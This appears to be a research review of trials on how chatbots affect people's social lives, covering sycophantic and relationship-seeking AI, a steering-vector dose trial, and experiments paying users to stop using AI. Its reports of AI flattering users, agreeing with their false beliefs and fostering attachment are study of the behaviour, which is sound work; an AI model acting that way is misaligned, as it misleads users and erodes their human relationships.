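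The team's explanation is that an AI's effortless understanding makes people seem disappointing by comparison. In the neutral arm, participants felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 of a point. In the sycophantic arm, the difference was only 0.13. This gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction in a statistical model. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the gap, and someone who has a bad week with their friends will probably report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction, whatever the AI does. A rival explanation is that sycophantic AI turns people against whoever they are in conflict with. In the team's further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person more.

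It is also unclear whether the sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it. A comparison with the no-AI arm could show which, but the paper's main results compare the AI arms with one another. People in the no-AI arm completed only the first and last surveys, and the paper lists satisfaction among the measures used in the weeks between. They also had no task, unlike the players of word games, and fewer of them dropped out (10% against 15.7% in the AI arms). Any difference between them and the chatbot users could partly reflect the work of taking part.

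The weaker preference for human advisers appeared early and lasted all three weeks. People in the sycophantic arm felt increasingly understood by the AI, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. However, their other ratings of the conversations stayed flat or fell slightly. The trial therefore provides little evidence that effects build up over three weeks, and the researchers leave open what would happen over months or years.

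In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best. Outside a trial, users may choose which kind of AI they use as well as how much they use it. A trial that assigns sycophancy at random estimates its average effect across everyone, including the many who would not have chosen it. The effect on people who seek it out could be larger or smaller.

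### Five days of personalised advice

In Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you*, the shortest of the four trials, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one arm the AI had no personal information. In another it received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, and in the third it received a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analysed 992. Dropout didn't differ detectably between arms.

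The researchers had expected that people might feel closer to an AI that had more information about them. Closeness rose by about 0.6 of a point from the first session to the fifth (95% confidence interval about 0.4 to 0.8), at much the same rate in every arm. Averaged over the five days, people whose AI had their questionnaire felt 0.06 of a point closer to it than people whose AI had no information about them (interval about −0.2 to 0.3). The difference for the AI with memory was 0.03, with a similar interval. Ratings of the AI's competence and usefulness also rose in all three arms.

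The paper reports that closeness grew by d = 0.19 per session. This figure isn't comparable with the effects of sycophancy, although they look the same size. The researchers divided by the unexplained day-to-day variation in each person's own ratings, while Ibrahim and colleagues divided by the spread between people.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the growth to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a difference between arms would be. Other changes during the week affect every arm, so they cancel out when researchers compare arms, but not when they compare Friday's answers with Monday's. The topics changed from day to day, and some may have prompted more intimate conversation than others. People who have given a project several evenings may rate it more favourably to justify the effort, and those who answer the same question five times may shift towards the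 answer they think the researchers want. The analysis also left out everyone who quit, some of whom may have been growing less fond of the AI.

To test whether repeated use makes people feel closer to a chatbot, researchers could randomly assign them to one session or five and ask everyone about closeness on the same day, after a conversation on the same topic. If those on their fifth session felt closer, repetition would be the likely cause. A group without AI couldn't test this directly, since its members would have no chatbot to rate.

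The trial's most worrying finding has the same weakness. After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In the arm with no personal information and the arm with memory, they had also become less comfortable asking people than before. The trial had no group without AI, so this drop could have other causes, such as spending five days thinking about what goes wrong in relationships.

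The arms also differed from each other, which is harder to attribute to other causes. People whose AI had their questionnaire answers ended the trial more comfortable asking experts than people whose AI had no information about them, by 0.30 of a point (interval about 0.1 to 0.5). The difference for friends was similar but wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers suggest that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a human adviser. They didn't test this explanation, and the result is one of many comparisons in the study.

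A difference between arms may not come from the feature an arm is named for, because randomisation only tests the arm as a whole. After the first session, people in the memory arm were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than people in the arm without personal information (d = −0.35). The AI had no earlier conversations to remember at that point, but its instructions on how to personalise replies already differed between the two arms, and the researchers think this may explain the gap.

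The team designed the trial to detect effects of 0.30 or more, so it could easily have missed small effects of personalisation. They had also rewritten the AI's instructions after it sometimes heightened people's emotions in a pilot, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of a chatbot that does this.

### Where the trials agree and differ

| Trial | What the researchers randomly assigned | Length | Contact asked of each chatbot user |
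|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and topic | Text or voice, and kind of conversation | 4 weeks | At least 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Companion chatbot | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | At least 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Sycophancy | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | 3 weeks | 12 conversations |
| Personalisation | No personal information, memory or questionnaire | 5 days | At least 1 hour 15 minutes |

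Neither of the trials that report on loneliness found a significant effect of the assigned condition, and the sycophancy trial found no detectable effect on time spent with others or emotional well-being. Large average harms within a few weeks therefore look unlikely in adults like these volunteers, at these doses. The doses were small, though. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day would exceed the Replika trial's three and a half hours in 11 days.

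The clearest changes were in how people saw the AI. Users felt more understood by it in the sycophancy trial and closer to it in the personalisation trial as the sessions went on. Only the sycophancy trial linked a randomly assigned behaviour of the AI to lower satisfaction with human company. It may have found an effect where the voice trial didn't because affirmation matters more than the sound of a voice, because satisfaction changes sooner than loneliness, or because its topics were chosen to make sycophancy harmful.

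The trials also differ on who is most at risk. Fang and colleagues found more dependence among people who trusted the AI and felt drawn to it, and Guingrich and Graziano point to people who want company. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had a larger effect on people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice. These findings can all be true, because trusting people may score higher on dependence in every arm without sycophancy affecting them more. Only comparing the randomised effect between trusting and distrustful people can show who is more susceptible, and that takes far more participants than comparing their average scores.

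Only the smallest of the four trials bases its main result on a comparison with people given no chatbot. Such comparisons are also becoming harder to interpret. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2026 surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. Many people in a control group will therefore have their own chatbot, so the trial will measure the effect of giving people an additional one.

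## The trial that varied the dose of relationship-seeking behaviour

The sycophancy trial compared strong affirmation with almost none, so it couldn't show what happens at the strengths in between. Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested five strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour, which makes their study the closest AI counterpart to a drug trial with several doses. They posted the first version in December 2025, and some estimates changed slightly in a later revision.

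A relationship-seeking AI acts as if it were building a personal bond with the user. It jokes, claims feelings and experiences, discloses more about itself over time and signals that it cares about the user. A relationship-avoiding AI is formal and impersonal.

### Setting a dose inside the model

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers transforms before the model chooses its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are a and the vector is v, the next layer receives a + λv, where the multiplier λ sets the dose.

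Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the vector was (0.4, −0.2, 0.6). With λ = 0.5, the next layer would receive (2.2, 4.9, 1.3). With λ = −1, it would receive (1.6, 5.2, 0.4), a step in the opposite direction. With λ = 0, the model behaves normally.

To find a vector that controls relationship-seeking, the team generated thousands of examples, each with a user's message, a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply. Leaving the rest of the model unchanged, they trained the vector so that adding it would make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the relationship-avoiding reply less likely, and subtracting it would do the reverse. Training in both directions mattered because the trial also used negative doses.

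In symbols, let π(r | a) be the probability that the model writes reply r when its activations are a. For each example, d is randomly set to +1 (add the vector) or −1 (subtract it). The change that this makes to the probability of a reply is

G(r) = log [ π(r | a + dv) / π(r | a) ]

and training looks for the v that minimises

−E [ log σ( dβ × (G(r₊) − G(r₋)) ) ]

Here r₊ is the relationship-seeking reply, r₋ is the relationship-avoiding one, and E is the average over all the examples and both values of d. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model may depart from the original.

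A vector of zeros changes nothing, so the quantity in the large brackets is log 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If adding a better vector makes the relationship-seeking reply three times as likely and the other reply half as likely, the difference between the two G values is log 6, or 1.79. Multiplying by 0.1 and applying σ gives 0.545, and the loss falls to 0.61.

The team trained vectors at different layers of two models and chose one that changed the behaviour strongly without making the text less coherent. The chosen vector acts at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B. Steering requires access to a model's internal numbers, and this model is open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them.

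Instructing the model to be slightly or extremely friendly would have been simpler. Kirk and colleagues preferred the vector because λ can take any value, whereas nobody knows how far apart "slightly" and "extremely" are. A participant can also tell a chatbot to stop pretending to be a friend, and a chatbot that is only following instructions may do so, which changes the dose mid-trial. Participants can't remove the vector by typing, although what they type still affects the replies.

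In a test scored by another AI model, relationship-seeking rose by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale for each unit of λ. The equivalent step in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The comparison used a different model for each method, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

The team also tested the doses in a calibration study, in which 297 participants read and held conversations at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and rated how warm, personal and human-like the AI was. The researchers dropped −1.5 and 1.5 after seeing signs that the text might be getting worse there. Between −1 and 1, the ratings rose linearly with strength, and they found no linear trend in how coherent the text seemed. A linear test would miss an equal loss of coherence at both ends of the range, so this result only partly rules out the possibility that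 people disliked the highest dose because its text was badly written.

### The two trials

The main trial ran for four weeks in spring 2025 with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census by age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to emotional or political conversations, and to an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. This made 20 groups of about 100 people, or about 400 people per dose. Participants talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. They chose from 25 topics of their assigned type, such as a problem at work or a proposed reform of the health service. The researchers instructed the political AI to argue for the policy under discussion, so the political conversations weren't a neutral control.

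Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, and dropout didn't differ detectably between the arms.

A second trial gave 1,506 other people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. It used the same doses and topics as the first, so comparing the two could show which effects appear only after repeated exposure. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, and someone who signs up for 20 conversations may have more free time, or more interest in chatbots, than someone who signs up for one.

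### A peak at the second-highest dose

The team's preregistered analysis compared the two warm doses (0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones (−0.5 and −1), averaged over the four weeks.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm AI compared with cold AI (points) |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end | +6.0 |
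| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal matters | +2.5 |

People enjoyed the warm AI more but didn't find it more useful. They saw it as about 14 points more like a friend and less like a tool, one of the largest effects in the study. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, even though 84% of the people whose AI had memory noticed it.

These averages pool λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, so they understate the effect of λ = 0.5. Engagingness, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked around that dose and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the highest dose repelled people, as an almost human robot can, because the AI's excessive emotion and claims of a life outside the chat made them sceptical.

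The team departed from the preregistered plan by choosing the curved model after seeing the data, but reports that the main findings also hold when each dose is treated as a separate category. The exact position of the peak is less certain. The most complex curve, a cubic, has four adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any pattern of averages across the trial's five doses. The trial tested no doses between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be at 0.3 or 0.7.

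The researchers also had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model released in 2025 matched λ = 0.28 on the trial's scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.39). If the peak is near 0.5, a company that made its chatbot somewhat warmer to win better ratings would also increase users' attachment to it.

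The fall at λ = 1 is not a reliable safeguard, because it was observed with only one vector in one model. The team acknowledges that this model was far smaller than the leading systems of its time. A more capable model might express the same warmth with better timing and tact, so its curve could keep rising.

### Liking less and wanting more

Psychologists measure liking by asking people how pleasant something is, much as drug researchers ask volunteers how much they like a dose. The researchers in this trial measured liking by averaging the engagingness and likeability ratings that participants gave after each conversation. They measured wanting through separation distress, asking participants each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

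In the first conversation, people rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold AI. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm AI's rating fell by 0.17 of a point per session as people got used to it, while the cold AI's rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold AI becoming more appealing. Companies that train their models on users' comparisons of replies within a single conversation will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

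Meanwhile, separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across the doses, plus 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ. The warm and cold doses are on average 1.5 units apart, so the gap between them grew by about 0.9 points a week, or less than 3 points from the first Friday to the last. This result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.045 after correction for multiple tests).

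Kirk and colleagues note that attachment also grows and excitement fades in good marriages, but they consider the pattern more worrying here because people's sense of being understood fell too. It fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warm AI. On average over the month, people still felt more understood by the warm AI than by the cold one.

Emotional topics also made the AI more engaging at first, but the advantage faded, and over the month people found these conversations less helpful than the political ones. However, reliance was 7 points higher with emotional topics than with political ones in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Part of this gap comes from the questionnaire. One of its two reliance questions was whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems and decisions between sessions, which is a more natural wish after discussing a divorce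 than after debating planning law.

At the end, people who had used the warm AI also rated themselves about 6 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. The team found no such effect a month after a single session. This supports the idea that repeated exposure matters, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

### Saying goodbye

At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye or just leave, which gave a measure of behaviour rather than questionnaire answers. The 44% who said goodbye had reported more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left (66 points against 36), which suggests that the choice reflects some attachment.

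In the single-session trial, 28% said goodbye, which gives an idea of how many people do so out of politeness or curiosity. The other 16 percentage points may reflect attachment that grew over the month. But people who volunteer for a month of conversations may also be more inclined to say goodbye, and participants have more reason to do so after 20 conversations than after one.

Comparing doses avoids this problem, but the result is mixed. Goodbyes were most common at the moderately warm dose, but the average rates for the warm and cold versions didn't differ detectably (P = 0.39) because many people also said goodbye to the coldest AI. The researchers think these people were curious to see how such a machine would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses. A goodbye can therefore reflect affection at one dose and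 curiosity at another, so the goodbye rate is a poor measure for comparing doses.

### Mood and wellbeing

The warm AI improved people's mood by about 3 points immediately after a conversation, but this benefit also shrank over the month. To look for lasting effects, the team combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health.

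In the first version of the paper, the difference between warm and cold AI was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely over four weeks. But both groups used an AI, so this comparison can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed them.

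People assigned emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people assigned political ones, by 0.09 standard deviations. The researchers also compared both groups with people who had only one session. Emotional health was about the same in the emotional-topics group as in the single-session group, but better in the political-topics group, by 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's first version and 0.09 in the revised one. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people who discussed emotional topics may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed. That conclusion depends on a comparison between two trials, which random assignment doesn't protect from bias. If it is right, the abstract's finding that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" applies better to emotional conversations than to AI use in general.

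The emotional conversations also took place with a general-purpose chatbot, and the researchers caution that chatbots designed for therapy may have different effects.

### Does the pattern amount to dependence?

Averages can't show whether the same people who liked the AI less also wanted it more. The team therefore estimated each person's trends in liking and wanting, then grouped people by whether each trend went up or down. The first version of the paper gives the share of people in each group.

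| | Liking rose | Liking fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8% | 23.4% | 68.2% |
| Wanting fell | 12.7% | 19.1% | 31.8% |
| Total | 57.5% | 42.5% | 100% |

Wanting rose while liking fell for 23.4% of participants (23.0% in the revised version), a pattern the team calls signals of dependency formation. This figure doesn't measure how many people were becoming dependent, because 29% (68.2% × 42.5%) would show the pattern even if the two trends were unrelated. The observed share is lower because liking and wanting usually move together. Some people would also have shown the pattern because of a bad day or a careless answer, especially as each trend in wanting was based on no more than four answers.

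The difference between arms is the better evidence, since the same kind of noise affects all of them. In the revised paper, the number needed to harm is 23 for warm AI compared with cold AI, and 11 for warm AI with emotional topics compared with cold AI with political ones. The first version gave 20 and 12. A number needed to harm of 20, with the paper's odds ratio of 1.32, implies that about 26% of people with a warm AI fell into the dependency group, against about 21% of people with a cold one. So most people who showed the pattern with a warm AI would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

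These figures are imprecise. The first version's P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 percentage points for the difference between warm and cold AI, or a number needed to harm of about 11 to more than 100. The tests were also one-sided, meaning that they tested only for an increase in the dependency pattern, which halves the P value. Doubling the published values gives 0.024 for warm AI, 0.074 for emotional topics and 0.008 for the combination, so the result for emotional topics alone would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is easiest to defend when researchers commit to a direction in advance, but the paper describes this analysis as exploratory.

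Cutting the trends at zero can also make a small difference between the groups look large. Suppose wanting rises slightly for everyone, while liking falls by a fifth of a point over the month for everyone with a warm AI and rises by a fifth of a point for everyone with a cold one. Everyone in the first group and no one in the second would count as showing signs of dependence, so the number needed to harm would be 1, although nobody would notice any change. In the actual trial, average liking fell a little with the warm AI and rose a little with the cold one, so a cut at zero was bound to separate the groups to some extent.

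Kirk and colleagues also compared the size of the trends by subtracting each person's trend in liking from their trend in wanting. The resulting score was higher in the companionship conditions, with a standardised effect between 0.44 and 0.65. This method uses more of the information, but the score rises when liking falls, even if wanting stays the same. The gap in average engagingness between warm and cold AI changed by about 7 points during the month, while the gap in average wanting changed by less than 3. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the extra appeal of warmth wears off than that warmth makes people increasingly want the AI.

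This analysis measures wanting with a single question, the one about sadness. A Harvard article on researcher Julian De Freitas's work lists four markers of attachment: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. The question covers only distress at separation. Its meaning also changed during the study, because the conversations stopped until Monday on the first three Fridays but ended for good on the fourth. Most of the rise in distress came in that last week, so it may reflect attachment that already existed but showed only when the separation was permanent.

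Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to finish after two, four or eight weeks and comparing how sad they are on their last day. They could also record who keeps using the chatbot without pay, as researchers did in the Replika trial.

It is also unclear which part of the AI's behaviour was responsible. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a separate study in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm models became about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, while models retrained to sound colder stayed as accurate as the originals. A steering vector works differently from retraining, but it may also increase sycophancy along with warmth. The trial therefore can't show whether people grew attached because the AI claimed to have feelings or because it agreed with them,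 and a developer would need to know which to fix the problem. A trial that varied warmth and agreement separately could show this.

Researchers also disagree about whether "dependence" is the right word for bonds like these. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that people can form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

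Kirk and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with addiction too. They note that a larger dose usually deepens dependence in drug use and gambling, but in this trial the largest dose put people off. Severe addiction also continues despite serious damage to health or livelihood. They saw nothing like that in their sample, and participants used the harm-reporting button only for technical faults. They add that the sample came from the general population and that reports of users in crisis suggest a route to serious harm for vulnerable people. The first version lists lonelier people and heavy AI users among those who responded more strongly, but its main analysis of this mostly identifies who gave higher ratings rather than whom the warm AI affected most.

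The team thinks heavy use is more likely to cause harm by displacing sleep, exercise and time with friends than through addiction. The trial could hardly have detected displacement, because it required at most ten minutes of use a day, five days a week, and few people would have to see less of their friends to fit that in. Displacement is easier to study by asking people who already use AI heavily to stop, then observing how they spend the time.

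## Experiments that take AI away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product and record what changes. Participants already have months or years of real use, which trials that assign people to weeks of chatbot use can't recreate. Researchers also don't have to expose anyone to something they suspect is harmful, although a person who relies on a chatbot for comfort or to meet deadlines may suffer from losing it.

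Taking AI away also makes practical sense because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a trial that introduces people to AI can measure its effects only on new users, and people who don't yet use AI are becoming harder to find.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment with 625 US adults who had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore tests whether an ordinary assistant affects people's social lives, and provides little evidence about artificial companions.

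The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for new messages, which revealed any use of that account on a phone or another computer. Use of a different assistant on a phone could go undetected unless the participant reported it. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group fully complied, according to both the monitoring and their own reports.

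A control group that gave up nothing would have had less reason to stay in the study, and its members might have answered differently because they knew they were only there for comparison. The control group instead gave up AI for one day, so everyone had to give up AI, and the comparison measures the effect of 13 more days without it.

| Outcome | Two weeks without AI compared with one day (standard deviations) |
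|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Emotional state | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising. That claim is based on the gap between the groups, which widened significantly from day to day. The average gap over the two weeks wasn't significant.

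Zhao and colleagues think AI displaces contact with people even when nobody uses it for company. In written comments at the end, 7.7% of the two-week group described asking people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 9.2% of comments, people described having more free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on a device. About 42% reported little or no change. People who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end of the second. This fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people socialised.

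### Other explanations for the drop in loneliness

The effect on loneliness is small and barely distinguishable from chance. If the reported P value of 0.028 is two-sided, it implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01. The team had preregistered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, so it didn't correct for testing both. The simplest correction would double the P value to 0.056.

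Participants also knew which group they were in, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial. A person paid $80 to go two weeks without AI may expect to become more sociable, and so notice and report more contact with other people. The control group's one-day ban only partly offsets this, because that group received $5.71 and had less reason to expect any change. However, people hoping to please the researchers would probably also have reported feeling happier, and emotional state didn't change significantly.

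The follow-up survey is another reason for caution. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time using AI than the control group. The ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference in use, but the margin of error for time spent was nearly eight times the size of the estimate, so the records neither confirm nor refute the self-reports.

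In the same survey, the two-week group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group (interval about −0.30 to −0.03). This doesn't show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI, because the earlier figure is an average over the two weeks of the ban and the two intervals overlap heavily.

Only 442 people answered the follow-up (76% of the two-week group and 66% of the control group), and they may differ from those who didn't. Suppose the same kinds of people answered in both groups, except that some controls dropped out who would have stayed if they had been in the two-week group. These missing controls would make up about 14% of a comparable control group (10.6 / 76.1). To produce a false difference of 0.16, they would need to be about 1.1 standard deviations less lonely than the controls who answered (0.16 / 0.14). That is a large gap, so these extra dropouts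 probably don't explain the whole result. But the calculation fails if the two groups lost different kinds of people, for example if those who found the ban isolating dropped out because of it.

Everyone in the trial had also agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who would have refused, probably including those who gain the most from AI and those who find it hardest to stop. The trial therefore can't show what a break would do for people who find it hardest to stop, the group that matters most for dependence.

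### Years of use and minutes a day

The effect was larger among people with older accounts and had no link with daily use, which suggests that minutes may be the wrong measure of exposure. If every minute with AI made people slightly lonelier, a ban that removed two hours a day should have helped more than one that removed 20 minutes. But a one-minute question to a chatbot can replace a half-hour phone call to a friend. If AI increases loneliness this way, the effect would depend on which tasks a person had handed over to AI, and people may hand over more over the years. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that AI becomes more integrated into people's routines.

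The evidence for this is weak. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates could hide a real link. All of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial had no light users for comparison. People who opened accounts early may also respond to a ban differently from later users.

Researchers could test the effect of years of use more directly by recruiting people when they first start using AI. They could randomly assign each person to take a two-week break after three months, one year or two years, and compare those on a break with those still using AI on the same dates. If the benefit of stopping grew with time, differences between early and late adopters couldn't explain it. People would still drop out over two years, and the AI products would change.

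### Stopping is not the reverse of starting

The effect of giving up AI may differ from the effect of taking it up, even in the same person. Someone who let friendships lapse over years of heavy chatbot use won't necessarily revive them in a fortnight without it. If they don't, a deactivation experiment would record no benefit from quitting, even though AI use had harmed them. People may also feel worse at first because they miss the product, as smokers do when they quit, and a short trial would count that discomfort as a benefit of using AI.

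A break from AI can also make a harmless product look harmful. People may feel refreshed because the break is new, or because it makes them think about how they spend their time.

This makes the lasting drop in loneliness harder to interpret. If using AI day to day makes people lonely, their loneliness should return once they start using it again. Two weeks may have been too short for that, or participants may have kept up the contacts they made during the ban. But the break itself may have helped them, in which case the result wouldn't measure a harm caused by AI.

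Another limit is that nearly everyone around the participant keeps using AI. A colleague they ask for help may give them an answer copied from a chatbot, or may have become less used to being asked. The experiment measures what one person gains by stopping, so it can't show how widespread adoption has changed social life.

These differences help explain why trials that assign AI use can find no significant effect on loneliness while Zhao and colleagues find a small one. A few minutes a day with a new chatbot adds little to most people's lives, but a ban interrupts habits they have built over months or years.

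### Lessons from Facebook and Instagram

Zhao and colleagues borrowed much of their design from experiments on social media. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. Their wellbeing improved, but they knew less about the news. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment, a sign that their earlier use had partly been a habit.

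*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger trial, held before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid some of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and paid the controls $25 to leave for one. People who left Facebook for longer reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

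Given these results, little can be concluded from the lack of a significant change in emotional state among people who gave up AI. At the follow-up, the two-week group's emotional state was 0.08 standard deviations better than the control group's, with an interval of about −0.07 to 0.22. An improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook is well within that range.

The larger trial also found that people spent most of the time they saved on other apps, whereas participants in the 2020 study had reported a substantial shift to offline activities. Some participants in the larger trial let the researchers track their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their use of it by 37 minutes a day but their total app use by only 9 minutes, so about three-quarters of the time went to other apps. For people who left Instagram, all of it did. The effect of leaving one platform is therefore partly the effect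 of using others more. AI researchers would need similar tracking to find out whether people who give up a chatbot spend the time with friends, as they report, or on social media.

As in the AI trial, the effects of leaving didn't differ detectably between people who had previously been heavier and lighter users. In exploratory analyses, leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, and leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 the most, by 0.111 standard deviations.

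The results of even a trial this large depend on who agrees to take part. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users in measured ways, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how ready people were to leave Facebook. Random assignment was still worthwhile, because when the team analysed the same data with standard non-experimental methods, the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

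### Measuring habit and self-control

Some economists define addiction as habit formation, where using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, where people use more of it than they would have chosen in advance. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) measured the two separately.

Researchers asked roughly 2,000 US adults to install an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive one, both or neither of two treatments.

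In the bonus treatment, people earned $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the bonus, which shows only that people respond to money. Without a habit, use should have returned to the control group's level as soon as the payments stopped. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after that.

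People in the limit treatment could set daily time limits on their own apps, but weren't paid to. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits strict enough to have reduced their original use, which someone content with their use would have no reason to set. The group used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People without either treatment also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even right after the researchers reminded them of their past use.

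The two problems reinforce each other, because an unplanned half-hour today strengthens the habit that leads to more use tomorrow. The paper represents habit as a stock that builds up with use and decays over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in a three-week period, sₜ is the stock of habit at its start, and ρ is the share that survives into the next period. In a simplified version, people don't plan ahead, and each unit of stock adds k minutes of use. The first drop after the bonus gives 19 = kρ × 56, so kρ is 0.34. The second gives 12 = kρ × (56ρ + 19), so ρ is about 0.29.

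If a person permanently cuts their use by one minute, the stock eventually falls by ρ / (1 − ρ), which reduces use by a further kρ / (1 − ρ), or 0.48 of a minute. Each further reduction weakens the habit again, so the total reduction is 1 / (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9 minutes. The 22-minute reduction from the limits would therefore grow to about 42 minutes. Allcott and colleagues estimate 48 minutes, or 31% of use, with a fuller model. Their estimate depends on the assumed form of the model and on a sample recruited through social media adverts at the start of the pandemic.

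A March 2026 decision, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms (Brookings, 2026). The bonus and limits can show that people use a product more than they would like, but not which design feature is responsible. Researchers would have to vary a feature at random to find out, as Kirk and colleagues did with a chatbot's warmth.

An AI version of the experiment would record people's use of assistants on all their devices, pay a random group to use them less for three weeks, and keep recording for months afterwards. Separately, it would let a random group set limits on their own use. Both parts would measure dependence by people's behavior, whereas Kirk and colleagues measured wanting with a question about sadness. Zhao and colleagues' follow-up resembles the first half of this design, but their usage records are too imprecise to show whether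 a habit had weakened.

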